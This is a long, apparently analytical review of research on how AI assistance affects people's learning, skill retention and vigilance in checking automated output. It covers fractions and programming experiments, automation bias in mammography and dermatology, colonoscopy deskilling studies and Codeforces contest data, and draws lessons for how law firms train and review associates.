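The first experiment exaggerates the harm. The researchers dropped participants who had solved fewer than three of the first twelve problems, but people who were bad at fractions could pass that test by copying the AI's answers, so more of them stayed in the AI group. When the researchers instead selected people with a test given before anyone had AI, the gap in solved problems shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping could have been due to chance. The reading experiment also selected people this way and found clear differences in both solving and skipping, though its analysis included only 168 people.

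These participants were paid the same whether they answered correctly or not, so they had nothing to lose by skipping a problem. A lawyer who gives up on a search risks her client's case and her own reputation, so she would probably persist longer. The reading result is still relevant because much of review is careful reading, which is easy to cut short.

In the improved fractions experiment, people who said they mostly asked the AI for answers solved 65% of the final problems. Those who asked for hints or clarification solved 76%, about the same as people who never had AI.

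If easy answers are the problem, a larger penalty for asking for help should protect learning. *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 124 university graduates, who solved logic puzzles by putting six objects in order using five clues. In the middle part of the experiment, some participants could ask a simulated AI to reveal the position of one object. They lost either 0.1 or 0.18 points per request and earned one point for solving a puzzle. Afterward, everyone solved puzzles without help.

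People who paid less for help asked for it about twice as often. Everyone improved with practice, but those with cheap help seem to have improved least. They placed 1.32 more correct objects per minute at the end than at the start, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive help and 1.95 for those with none. The groups were equally accurate at the end, but the people with cheap help were slower. This is weak evidence for charging for help, because the differences in requests and improvement met only a lenient statistical standard. Two-fifths of the people who could ask for help never did, which made any effect harder to detect.

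Wu and colleagues found a somewhat clearer pattern in how long people thought before asking. Those who spent a larger share of their time working alone improved more, while the number of requests did not predict improvement. For an associate, this would favor working on a question for a while before opening the AI memo, however often she consults it later. But participants chose how long to think, so those who thought longer may have been people who would have improved more anyway.

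### Why the results conflict

These trials differ in which part of the work AI took over. Shen and Tamkin's programmers apparently learned to debug by running into errors, and AI spared them many of those errors. The Middlebury students learned facts about their topic mostly by reading, while AI did some of their writing. In the fractions experiments, AI did the same work that people later had to do alone.

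AI may therefore do the most harm when it replaces the activity that builds the skill, and help when it frees time for that activity. If lawyers learn to find missing authorities mainly through research, they should lose little by having AI write up the results. They could lose a good deal if they learn by committing to an answer and having a partner correct it. The Middlebury essays don't fit this explanation perfectly, because students who could use AI to write the first essay wrote slightly better ones on their own a week later.

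The incentives differed too. Shen and Tamkin told the programmers to work quickly and paid them a flat fee, while the Middlebury students earned lottery tickets for correct answers and good essays. An associate with a billing target and a deadline is more like the programmers.

The results also depend on what AI is compared with. In an experiment described in *Verification Learning Theory* (2026), management consultants did data science tasks better while they had GPT-4. Later, without it, they knew no more, and apparently no less, than consultants who had used ordinary online resources.

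Contractor and Reyes compared their results with those of 13 other randomized experiments that tested people without AI after they had learned with it. Across the estimates, AI raised later scores by an average of 0.18 standard deviations. Some estimates showed losses, often in settings where AI could do the practice for the learner, while the gains often came from designs where it acted as a coach. Many of the experiments used specially designed tutoring systems, so the average is weak evidence of how a law firm's drafting tool would affect learning.

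*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (Fan, 2026) reviews this research and separates two explanations that are easy to confuse. One is the condition researchers assign, such as a tool that gives answers or one that gives hints, and the other is who does the thinking. The assigned condition doesn't determine who does the thinking, because someone may copy down hints without thinking or check a complete answer carefully.

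Trials that assigned participants to different conditions provide stronger evidence. Fan describes a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about a thousand high school students practiced mathematics. Students with an ordinary GPT-4 tutor did 48% better during practice but 17% worse on a later exam without AI than students who never had a tutor. Students whose tutor used the same model but gave hints instead of solutions did 127% better during practice, with no detectable loss on the exam. In another trial that Fan describes, 968 people practiced empathic communication while AI evaluated and guided them, and they improved by nearly one standard deviation.

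None of the experiments that Fan reviewed randomly assigned how much of the thinking people did. Fan therefore calls the idea that learning depends on who does the thinking "strong, consistent, but not yet established". Because people choose how to use AI, those who score higher may have been abler to begin with. Suppose that abler programmers ask for explanations and would score 70% in any case, while weaker ones let AI write the code and would score 40% in any case. Those who asked for explanations would score 30 points higher, even though asking had no effect on their scores.

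In the improved fractions experiment, 37 people with access to AI said they had not used it. They practiced in much the same way as the people who never had access, yet they solved 89% of the final problems, compared with 77% for those without access. Since neither group used AI, the people who declined it were probably more able or more motivated, even though the short test at the start had not shown a clear difference. The same cause may explain some of the gap between people who asked for answers and people who asked for hints.

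A law firm can give new associates a tool that comments on their drafts but does not write them, but it cannot be sure that they will think. More effort is also not always better for beginners. Fan cites a semester-long trial with 329 students in which AI feedback that only prompted them to reflect led to fewer revisions than feedback that also told them what to change. An associate who has never seen a motion to dismiss may need to see one before questions about her own draft help her much.

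### From an afternoon to a legal career

The longest delay before a test in any of these trials was 45 days. Fan reports that in that trial, Barcaui (2025), 120 undergraduates took a surprise test, and those who had studied with an unrestricted chatbot scored 11 percentage points lower than those who had studied in traditional ways. The result shows that a loss in learning can last beyond the study session. But the trial tested knowledge from one period of study, whereas a lawyer's judgment comes from hundreds of matters over many years.

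Short trials could exaggerate the long-term harm. An associate who learns too little about waiver from one AI memo may come across the subject again in the next five. Shen and Tamkin's programmers would probably have learned Trio's main concepts eventually if they had kept using the library. People may also get better at learning with AI once they find out what they cannot do without it.

But the harm could also build up. An associate who learns less from her first twenty memos is less able to question the AI in the next twenty, and so may learn less from those too. Liu, Christian and colleagues suggest that each task people hand over to AI makes working alone feel harder by comparison, which makes them more likely to hand over the next one. None of these experiments followed people long enough to show whether they more often catch up or fall behind.

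The programming results apply more directly to an established lawyer taking on a new field than to a complete beginner. More than half of Shen and Tamkin's participants had been coding for at least seven years, and participants with AI scored lower on average at every level of experience. If the result carries over to law, a partner who relies on AI in an unfamiliar area could end up understanding it less well than she would have without AI. A first-year associate has to learn the law of a particular field and also how to read and argue from cases, and these trials provide little evidence about how AI affects learning to work with cases.

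People might learn some review skills quickly enough for a short experiment to test them properly. *Verification Learning Theory* gives the example of a sports drink whose maker cites a trial with trained athletes to claim that the drink helps people who rarely exercise. Someone who has learned to ask whether a study covered the right people can use that question on any topic. Similarly, a legal reviewer can learn to ask whether her client's case shares the facts that decided a cited case. An afternoon of exercises might teach her to ask that, but it could not teach her which cases exist in a field. *Verification Learning Theory* treats transfer to new subjects as untested.

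*Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) points out that the existing studies differ in task, comparison group and timing, and that none can replace a delayed test of people's ability to verify. In law, such a test would have associates review flawed memos on new subjects without AI, months after their training.

Firms have a practical reason to run tests like this themselves, because work done with AI is a poor guide to what someone can do alone. In Balepur and colleagues' trial, students with more programming knowledge built better games when they wrote the code themselves, but nearly everyone did well with the agent. *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026) describes a game experiment in which people who did better with AI tended to do worse without it. After playing alone, people who had previously had AI also rated their success higher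 than people who had never had it, although they did not reliably perform better. A partner who sees only an associate's AI-assisted memos could easily overestimate what the associate can do alone.

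## Experiments on people checking automated output

A lawyer who could find an error in a colleague's memo may miss the same error in an AI draft if she has learned that the tool is usually right. In the Los Angeles default-judgment study, law students who used an AI tool accepted some of its mistakes, while students without the tool avoided them. Most other experiments on this problem come from medicine and psychology.

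### Why people check reliable systems less

Parasuraman and Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, reviewed decades of research on people who monitor machines and explained their mistakes mainly by where their attention goes. People with several things to do gain little from watching a system that is nearly always right, so they turn to more pressing work. The result is automation complacency, or checking a system less closely than its reliability warrants. Automation bias can arise in a similar way, when a person accepts a recommendation early and never examines the evidence against it. Both experts and novices showed these problems, and simple practice did not eliminate complacency.

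Automation bias also leads people to miss problems that a machine did not flag, according to research summarized in *Trusting the Tool* (Liu and Gao, 2026). In the supply contract example, a legal reviewer might overlook the missing waiver decision because the memo does not mention waiver.

Errors can become harder to catch as they become rarer, even if the reviewer is as skilled as before. Suppose she reads 1,000 statements in AI drafts. She doubts 90% of the wrong statements and 10% of the correct ones, and needs ten minutes to check each statement she doubts.

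| | Tool wrong 20% of the time | Tool wrong 1% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statements | 200 | 10 |
| Wrong statements that seem odd | 180 | 9 |
| Correct statements that seem odd | 80 | 99 |
| Share of her doubts that are justified | 69% | 8% |
| Time spent per error found | 14 minutes | 2 hours |

With the better tool, eleven of every twelve doubts turn out to be unfounded, so she will probably start to ignore them. If she looks into only a third, she catches three of the ten errors and misses seven. With the worse tool, she looked into every doubt and missed twenty errors. Her clients are therefore better off with the better tool, even though she now catches 30% of the errors instead of 90%. *Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* raises the possibility that radiologists have a related problem, unconsciously changing how readily they flag an abnormality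 when the share of cancers in their reading list changes.

### How much experience protects

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested whether experience protects people from wrong advice. In the experiment, 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms on a standard scale of suspicion, with suggestions from what they believed was an AI system. The suggestions were right for the first ten images and wrong for 12 of the next 40. In a smaller experiment, *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers examined 20 brain scans with and without AI. On some scans, the AI marked an aneurysm (a bulge in an artery) that was not there.

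| Readers' experience | Mammograms rated correctly, AI right | Mammograms rated correctly, AI wrong | Scans rated unremarkable, no AI | Same scans, AI false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% | 63% | 23% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% | 60% | 47% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% | 63% | 63% |

Experience made almost no difference to the radiologists' accuracy when the mammogram suggestions were right. When the suggestions were wrong, the most experienced radiologists gave the correct rating more than twice as often as the least experienced, but still erred more than half the time. A law firm that compared its reviewers on ordinary AI drafts might likewise see little difference between them, because it would show up mainly on the few drafts with serious errors.

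The mammogram figures probably exaggerate the harm. Dratsch and colleagues did not have anyone read the same images without AI, so difficult images may explain some of the wrong ratings. *Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026), a review of AI in medical diagnosis, adds that the AI was simulated, that it was wrong far more often than tools in clinical use, and that no patient's care depended on the ratings. In a Milan study described in AuntMinnieEurope's *Women's Imaging Insider*, radiologists followed deliberately wrong advice in only about a third of cases. The aneurysm experiment did include a comparison without AI, and the false alarms had no effect on the very experienced readers. But each percentage for the brain scans comes from only 30 readings.

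Beginners may be especially easy to mislead when an AI's answer comes with an explanation. Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, had 623 lay people decide whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was wrong on two of each person's twelve images. When people saw only its prediction, their accuracy rose by 8.6 percentage points if the prediction was right and fell by 14.6 if it was wrong. When a language model also explained the prediction, the gain was 13.4 points and the loss 21.1. The explanations rarely described features that were not in the picture, but they often treated ambiguous features as clear signs of disease. A memo that cites a real case for more than the court decided may mislead an inexperienced reader in the same way.

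Xu and colleagues also gave 153 primary care physicians the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph. According to Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, the physicians' accuracy held steady when the AI gave wrong advice with a convincing explanation, while medical students doing the same task deferred to the AI more. Xu thinks experts test the explanation against what they know, while less experienced people may treat it as part of the evidence. That is plausible, but the physicians also had little accuracy to lose, since their first answer without AI was right only 11.5% of the time.

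Experience therefore protected doctors, but unevenly. The gap in accuracy between cases with right and wrong advice was about 60 points for inexperienced mammogram readers and 37 for very experienced ones, while experience apparently protected doctors completely against false reports of aneurysms. Since these doctors learned by judging images, the results support the view that practice in judging can protect a reviewer. They cannot show whether a lawyer who has also drafted would be better protected.

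### Failing to look and being unable to see

A reviewer may miss an error because she did not look closely enough or because she doesn't know enough to recognize it. Law firms can help with the first problem by giving reviewers more time and stricter checking procedures, but the second requires reviewers to have more knowledge.

Taib, Partridge and colleagues (2026), in *Automation bias in action*, came close to separating the two by testing the same people with and without AI. Ten readers from the British breast screening program, with a median of 14 years' experience, read 60 mammograms while cameras tracked their eyes. Six weeks later they read the same mammograms with a commercial AI tool that marked suspicious areas. The researchers had deliberately included 14 cancers that the tool missed.

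The readers' median detection rate for those cancers was 71% without AI and 39% with it. They missed roughly 29 of every hundred such cancers even without AI, and another 32 only when they had it. They had found many of those 32 before, so lack of skill can't explain why they missed them later.

Looking less seems to explain only a small part of the loss. The readers' eyes settled on a point 0.44 times per second with AI and 0.47 times per second without it, a difference of about 6%. The readers may have looked at a tumor and decided it was harmless because the tool had not marked it, but the overall rate cannot show whether they looked at the tumor.

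The readers may also have become less willing to call anything suspicious. They correctly cleared 21% of the healthy mammograms that the tool wrongly marked when working without AI, and 39% when working with it. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* shows one such image, on which the tool had put marks with suspicion scores of 35% and 10%. Six of the ten readers raised a false alarm on it without AI, but only two did with AI. The low scores may have reassured them. All the readers worked without AI first, so something else that changed between the two rounds may also have contributed.

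Looking at less of an image is not always harmful. In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search*, radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them with cancer, and were better at telling which ones showed cancer when they had AI support. Their gaze covered less of the breast, according to *Sharper Screening*, but they took about as long as they did without AI. AI support can also improve results in real screening. Sánchez describes a Swedish trial of 105,934 women in which radiologists with AI found 6.4 cancers per thousand women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and did 44% less reading. In the eye-tracking experiment with 60 mammograms, the tool was wrong on 28 because the researchers had chosen the mammograms to include many errors.

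Lawyers who use automated citation checkers will face a problem similar to that of the unmarked cancers. If a checker flags three of a brief's 40 citations, the reviewer may treat the other 37 as cleared. But the more thorough of the two checkers compared earlier missed 17% of the cases that did not support the statement they were cited for.

### Cognitive surrender

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, use the term "cognitive surrender" for adopting an AI's answer with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself. They distinguish this from deliberately handing over a limited task, as one does with a calculator. Across three experiments, 1,372 people tried to solve puzzles in which the answer that seems obvious is wrong. In the best-known such puzzle, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people say the ball costs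 ten cents, but it costs five.

Some participants could consult a chatbot while solving puzzles. The researchers had secretly instructed it to give the correct answer to some puzzles and the obvious wrong answer to others, with a short explanation each time. In the first experiment, people without the chatbot solved 46% of the puzzles. People with the chatbot solved 71% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. They were also more confident in their answers than people without it (77% against 65%), although about half of the chatbot's answers were wrong.

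People who consulted the chatbot when it was wrong followed it about 80% of the time. That figure overstates how many of them gave up their own judgment, because many people reach the same wrong answer by themselves. The fall from 46% to 32% is a better measure, and it means that people with a faulty chatbot solved nearly a third fewer puzzles than they otherwise would have. The drop was presumably larger when people consulted the chatbot, which they did on only about half of the puzzles.

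With a time limit of thirty seconds per puzzle, people who used the chatbot at least twice solved 12% of puzzles when it was wrong, down from 20% without the limit. When it was right, they still solved 71%, far more than people solved alone under the same limit. A lawyer may therefore find AI most useful under a deadline, when she is least able to catch its mistakes.

In the third experiment, Shaw and Nave paid some participants for each correct answer and immediately told them whether they had been right. These people rejected the chatbot's wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. But they also solved more puzzles without AI.

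| | No rewards or feedback | Rewards and feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Solved without the chatbot | 42.4% | 64.2% |
| Solved when the chatbot was wrong | 30.7% | 45.5% |
| Share of correct answers lost | 28% | 29% |

Wrong advice reduced the number of puzzles solved by about the same proportion in both groups. Rewards and feedback seem to have made people think harder in general, without making them less likely to be misled by the chatbot.

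Here too, people who scored higher on a short intelligence test were better at resisting wrong answers, as were people who enjoy demanding thinking. Those who trusted AI more did worse. The test measured general reasoning ability, so the results give little evidence of how much knowledge of contract law would help a reviewer.

### Training and accuracy ratings

People who have been taught about AI's weaknesses can still be misled by its errors. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course in AI literacy. They worked through six invented cases and could consult ChatGPT, which about 70% did. For a randomly chosen group, the researchers inserted serious errors into the advice on three of the cases. These physicians scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than those whose advice had no errors.

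As Sánchez points out, every physician in the trial had taken the course, so the trial cannot show whether the course helped. No group worked without AI, so some of the difference may come from good advice helping the comparison group rather than from bad advice doing harm.

People also defer to other people. In another experiment that Sánchez describes, wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about as much whether they were told it came from a human expert or from AI. A partner may believe a confident memo from a trusted colleague as readily as one from AI. To learn whether AI drafts make review worse, researchers would need to give lawyers the same flawed memo and tell half of them that a person wrote it and the other half that AI did.

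Ratings that draw attention to doubtful advice look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a similar trial in 2026 with 72 physicians who had AI training. All could consult ChatGPT's recommendations, half of which contained serious errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each recommendation, based on ratings by three other AI models. This group scored 7.6 percentage points higher, though the true benefit could plausibly be between 1.4 and 13.9 points.

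A law firm could similarly have other models rate each statement in a draft. But a favorable rating on a false statement could reassure a reviewer who might otherwise have checked it, much as the absence of a mark may have reassured the mammogram readers. The firm would need to measure how often that happened.

### Committing to an answer first

Another remedy is to have people decide before they see the machine's answer. Xu and colleagues randomly assigned participants either to make a diagnosis before seeing the AI's suggestion or to see the suggestion from the start. When the AI was wrong, both lay people and physicians did worse if they had seen its suggestion first. According to Columbia DBMI, physicians were especially likely to defer to the AI when they saw its suggestion first, along with an explanation.

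Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026), in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial*, found no overall benefit from having doctors give their own analysis before seeing the AI's. Seventy doctors diagnosed written cases with a specially instructed version of GPT-4. One group saw the AI's analysis first, and the other gave their own first. In both groups, the AI then compared the two analyses and criticized each diagnosis.

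| | AI first | Doctor first |
|---|---|---|
| Average score | 85% | 82% |
| Average time per case | 631 seconds | 688 seconds |
| Never questioned the AI further | 11% | 33% |
| Would use the tool in daily work | 96% | 95% |

Doctors with only conventional resources scored 75%, so both methods helped. The three-point difference between the two methods could be due to chance, but the AI-first group scored 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps, a difference less likely to be due to chance.

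Doctors liked both methods about equally, and answering first took only 57 seconds longer, a difference that could also be due to chance. The difference grew to 92 seconds, or about 15%, when the researchers excluded six doctors who had not followed the instructions. All six were supposed to answer first, and some had pasted the case into the tool without their own answers. A firm that relies on reviewers to answer first should probably check that they do.

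How often the AI was right helps reconcile the two experiments. In Everett and colleagues' trial, the AI scored about 90% by itself and nobody planted errors, so doctors usually gained by following it. Committing to an answer first is most useful when the AI is wrong. Suppose it raises a reviewer's accuracy by ten points on bad drafts but lowers it by one point on good drafts, because she sticks to some of her own mistakes. It then raises her average accuracy only if more than one draft in eleven is bad. It could still be worthwhile with fewer bad drafts if missing a serious error does much more harm than slightly weakening a good memo.

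People who commit to an answer first can still change their minds. After seeing the AI's analysis, doctors in that group improved their final diagnosis or next steps in 52 cases and made them worse in 12. But the AI's analysis may be less independent if it is given their answer first. In a sample of 58 cases that Everett and colleagues examined, all three of the doctor's initial diagnoses appeared in the AI's supposedly independent analysis 48% of the time when the doctor had gone first, compared with 3% when the AI had. An associate who gives the tool her list of issues before it drafts a memo may get back a memo with the same gaps. She should write down her list and keep it from the tool until the draft is finished.

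### From a single image to a long draft

The participants in these experiments mostly made one judgment at a time about an image, a puzzle or a short case. A brief may contain hundreds of statements, and its reviewer has to decide which ones to check as well as whether they are correct. She may also have several errors to catch. If a brief contains three errors and she has an independent 90% chance of catching each one, she catches all three 73% of the time, but only 22% of the time if complacency reduces that chance to 60%.

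Lawyers usually have more time than these participants and more sources to consult. The mammogram readers in the eye-tracking experiment typically spent 25 to 34 seconds on a case, and the people solving puzzles had nothing to look up. So the laboratory results probably overstate how often a careful lawyer would accept a false statement that she could check. They are more relevant to a lawyer with many drafts to approve and little time.

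Some parts of a draft are also easier to check than others. Sánchez suggests that AI has helped more in reading images than in open-ended diagnosis because a doctor can quickly inspect a marked area, whereas checking a fluent diagnosis takes much the same reasoning as making one. According to Liu and Gao's summary, explanations reduce overreliance when checking the machine's work is easier than doing the task oneself. Linking each citation to the exact passage should therefore help a legal reviewer catch altered quotations and some misstated holdings.

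Such links would not help her find the missing waiver decision. Most of the remedies in these experiments help people use knowledge they already have. For example, a list of issues written before she opens the memo may remind her to consider waiver if she has forgotten it. Neither the list nor an extra hour with the memo is likely to help if she has never learned about waiver, unless her own research turns up the point.

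Legal reviewers also seldom get the immediate feedback that Shaw and Nave gave their participants. A firm could provide it by planting errors in some drafts, telling the reviewer afterward which ones she missed, and removing any still in the draft. This would also make errors more common. In the earlier example with the better tool, adding 40 false statements to the 1,000 would raise the share of her doubts that are justified from 8% to 31%, giving her more reason to keep following up on her doubts. The firm would have to pay for the time she spent finding the planted errors.

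## Field studies of skill after automation

A lawyer who stops drafting would lose her skill over months or years, but most experiments on checking automated output lasted no more than an afternoon. Field studies follow professionals for longer and in their ordinary work. The most detailed ones come from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the large bowel to look for growths, including adenomas, which can turn into cancer. AI tools now analyze the live video and draw a box around anything suspicious.

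Researchers usually measure a doctor's skill at colonoscopy by the adenoma detection rate, the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more cancers. Law has no comparable figure, because nobody routinely counts how often a partner finds an error in a draft.

### Polish doctors on days without AI

In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied 19 doctors at four Polish clinics. Each had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies, and they averaged almost 28 years of experience. The clinics introduced AI in late 2021 for a trial in which the procedure date determined whether the tool was on. The researchers compared colonoscopies done without AI in roughly the three months before the tools arrived with those done without AI in the three months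 after.

The doctors found adenomas in 28.4% of patients before (226 of 795) and 22.4% after (145 of 648). The true fall could plausibly be from 1.6 to 10.5 percentage points. The fall remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex.

This is the best-known evidence that AI can deskill experienced professionals, but Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, cautioned in Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025) that factors besides AI may have influenced the findings. All four clinics introduced AI at about the same time, so there was no comparison group to show what would have happened without it.

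The doctors' workload also changed. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening program on January 1, 2022, and the clinics used the free capacity for patients on their waiting lists. The clinics did 1,382 procedures in the second period, including those with AI, up from 795 in the first. Busier doctors may have spent less time looking for adenomas in each patient, but the researchers had no data on this. The additional patients may also have had fewer adenomas for reasons other than age and sex.

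The results on days with AI don't settle what caused the decline. On those days, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, no better than they had done without AI a few months earlier, although AI had raised detection by about eight percentage points across 20 randomized trials. Rushed doctors or healthier patients could explain this, since either would have lowered detection both with and without AI. Budzyń and colleagues suggest instead that the earlier trials exaggerated AI's benefit, because using AI had already made the doctors in them worse at working without it.

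The fall was also uneven. The detection rate for the five women among the doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 men fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, a drop that could be due to chance. If both groups had kept their earlier rates, they would have found adenomas in about 40 more patients in the second period. The women account for about two-thirds of that shortfall, although they did about a quarter of the procedures. Rates fell most at the two clinics where they were initially highest, which Budzyń and colleagues concede could be regression to the mean.

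Even if AI caused the fall, the doctors probably still knew how to recognize an adenoma. Budzyń and colleagues consider it unlikely that such experienced doctors' skills changed much in so short a time. They suspect that the doctors became less motivated and focused when they worked without AI. A law firm could presumably correct inattention faster than it could replace lost knowledge.

In a letter with the same title as the study, Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) offer a milder interpretation, which they call "skill reallocation". A doctor who expects AI to spot growths may put less effort into spotting them and more into exposing hidden parts of the bowel wall. This becomes unsafe only if nobody maintains the skills that doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. They recommend that hospitals measure performance with and without AI separately and schedule practice with the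 tool off. Budzyń and two coauthors replied that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, not definitive conclusions.

### Norwegian doctors after AI was removed

In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 procedures. Each doctor worked first without AI, then with it, then without it again. Seven were inexperienced, with 100 to 1,000 previous colonoscopies, and six had done more. The researchers counted procedures in which the doctor found at least one growth (polyp) of five millimeters or more, whether or not it was an adenoma.

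With AI, the inexperienced doctors' rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5%, while the experienced doctors' rate changed little, from 28.3% to 26.7%. The table compares the two studies' results for work without AI.

| | Poland | Norway |
|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 19, all very experienced | 6 experienced, 7 inexperienced |
| When the later procedures took place | While the doctors used AI on other days | After the doctors had stopped using AI |
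| What counted as a find | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
| Experienced doctors, before and after | 28.4% and 22.4% | 28.3% and 27.2% |
| Inexperienced doctors, before and after | Not included | 31.9% and 36.3% |

Neither Norwegian group showed a clear lasting change. The inexperienced doctors' apparent gain almost vanished when Pedersen and colleagues adjusted for which doctor did each procedure, because the doctors with the lowest initial rates did few of the later ones. But the study was too small to rule out a loss of about five points in either group, which would be nearly as large as the Polish loss. Three of the seven inexperienced doctors did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. The inexperienced doctors had also gained more than a year of experience since the first phase, which could have hidden a loss caused by AI.

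Pedersen and colleagues think the timing may explain why their results differ from the Polish ones. If doctors look less carefully while they are used to AI, the habit may fade once the tool is gone. Lawyers are more like the Polish doctors, because they will keep using AI for most work and only sometimes work without it.

The two studies may also have reached different results because they used different measures. A doctor who started to miss only tiny growths would do worse by the Polish measure but not by the Norwegian one. The Polish doctors found about as many advanced adenomas per procedure as before (0.062 and 0.063), which fits this explanation, though advanced adenomas were too rare to confirm it. The experienced Norwegian doctors probably never relied much on AI, since it did not help them find more polyps, and this may also explain the difference.

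Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which detection without AI did not decline after the tools arrived. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved faster. But doctors may improve over three years for many reasons.

These are mostly studies of deskilling, and colonoscopy resembles legal review in one important way: the doctor searches for faults without knowing how many there are. But a doctor using AI still examines the whole bowel, so she keeps practicing the skill that the researchers later test. She is closer to a lawyer who writes her own brief and runs a citation checker on it than to one who no longer drafts. An adenoma also usually passes in front of the camera at some point, whereas the memo in the supply contract example omits the waiver decision entirely.

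The researchers also measured how much doctors found without AI, not how many of the AI's misses they caught. A lawyer reviewing an AI draft needs to catch what the AI missed, so the mammography experiments with unmarked cancers are closer to that problem.

### Pilots, accountants and call-center workers

Airline pilots are closer to lawyers who have stopped drafting, because the autopilot takes over the flying itself. Ebbatson and colleagues (2010) found that pilots' skill at flying by hand depended more on how much they had recently flown by hand than on their total career hours. The US Federal Aviation Administration has since advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when conditions are suitable.

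If the same is true of legal skills, a partner who drafted for twenty years cannot rely on that experience indefinitely. But pilots who often fly by hand may do so because they are already good at it. Flying by hand also depends on physical coordination, which may fade faster than knowledge of contract law.

Ebbatson and colleagues tested pilots on the task that automation had taken over, not the one it had left to them. Their result suggests that a lawyer who only reviews will get worse at drafting, but it does not show that she will get worse at reviewing, which she still does every day. She would need her drafting skill mainly when a draft was so bad that she had to write a new one.

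Rinta-Kahila and colleagues studied an accounting firm where reliance on automated software eroded accountants' expertise in tasks for which they remained accountable (cited in Yao, 2026, *When the Scaffold Stays On*). A partner who signs AI-drafted briefs is in much the same position. A study of one firm cannot show how common the problem is, but it suggests that responsibility for the result is not enough to maintain people's skills.

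Workers in a call center had the opposite experience. Yao reports that Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that during outages of an AI assistant, workers who had used it still handled chats faster than they had before they got it. They had apparently learned from its suggestions. The workers still dealt with customers themselves, and customers presumably raised similar problems often. An associate who sees a good AI draft of a standard clause fifty times may learn it in the same way, but she would see far fewer examples of an unusual dispute.

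### Trainees who learned with AI

Results from these experienced workers can't show what happens to people who have AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, looked back at six doctors who had learned colonoscopy at one Polish center, three with AI and three without. All had to complete at least 500 supervised procedures. The researchers examined each doctor's first 1,000 procedures after training, all done without AI.

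| | Trained with AI | Trained without AI |
|---|---|---|
| Procedures that found an adenoma | 35.5% | 30.3% |
| Procedures that found a sessile lesion (a flat growth that is easy to miss) | 12.5% | 7.1% |
| Typical time spent looking | 9 minutes | 8 minutes |

This is the opposite of never-skilling. Orzeszko and colleagues think the trainees learned to examine the bowel thoroughly because the AI gave frequent alerts, including false alarms. The available times fit that explanation, but times were missing for 38% of procedures.

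The six thousand procedures came from only six trainee doctors, who were not randomly assigned to the two kinds of training and had different mentors. Earlier research found trainees' detection rates between 14% and 36%, so a standard deviation of five percentage points between doctors is plausible. With that much variation, the average rates of two groups of three doctors would differ by at least five points about one time in five, even if AI had no effect. The result is a reason to doubt that AI always harms beginners, but only weak evidence that it helps them.

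The trainees also did much of the work themselves. They handled the instrument, searched the bowel and decided whether each alert was right, while a supervisor watched. This fits the learning experiments, where AI did less harm when people still did the activity that builds the skill. The trainees' legal equivalent would be an associate who researched and drafted a memo while an AI tool flagged possible problems.

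Surgical trainees fared worse when a robot reduced their part in the operation. Yao describes Beane's research on robotic surgery, in which the expert at the console controls the procedure and needs less help from the trainee. The approved ways of learning surgery stopped working, and some trainees found their own alternatives.

In Fortune (2025), Kercher describes associates who now check and edit AI drafts instead of doing the initial research and writing, but remain responsible for the accuracy of memos and citations. They have more to do than a trainee watching a robot, but unlike the colonoscopy trainees, who carried out the search on every patient, they don't do the initial research.

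### Programmers in contests without AI

Yao's own study of people who want to reach the top of their field followed 10,419 Codeforces users from 2018 to 2025. Codeforces is a website where anyone can practice programming and enter contests, and nothing prevents users from practicing with AI. Some also compete in the International Collegiate Programming Contest or the International Olympiad in Informatics, whose finals ban AI and usually take place in person under supervision.

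The website does not record who uses AI, so Yao inferred it from how people practiced. Someone pasting in AI-written code would be expected to solve more problems on the first attempt, need fewer attempts and make fewer quick corrections after a failure. Yao then looked at how this pattern related to changes in users' contest ratings, which work like chess ratings.

Among users whom Yao had not linked to either AI-free contest, those with a more AI-like style improved less after ChatGPT's release. A style one standard deviation more AI-like was associated with a rating gain about 18 points smaller, while users gained 300 points on average. The association was strongest among people who started competing after AI coding tools appeared. Yao found no clear association among users who had reached the AI-free contests.

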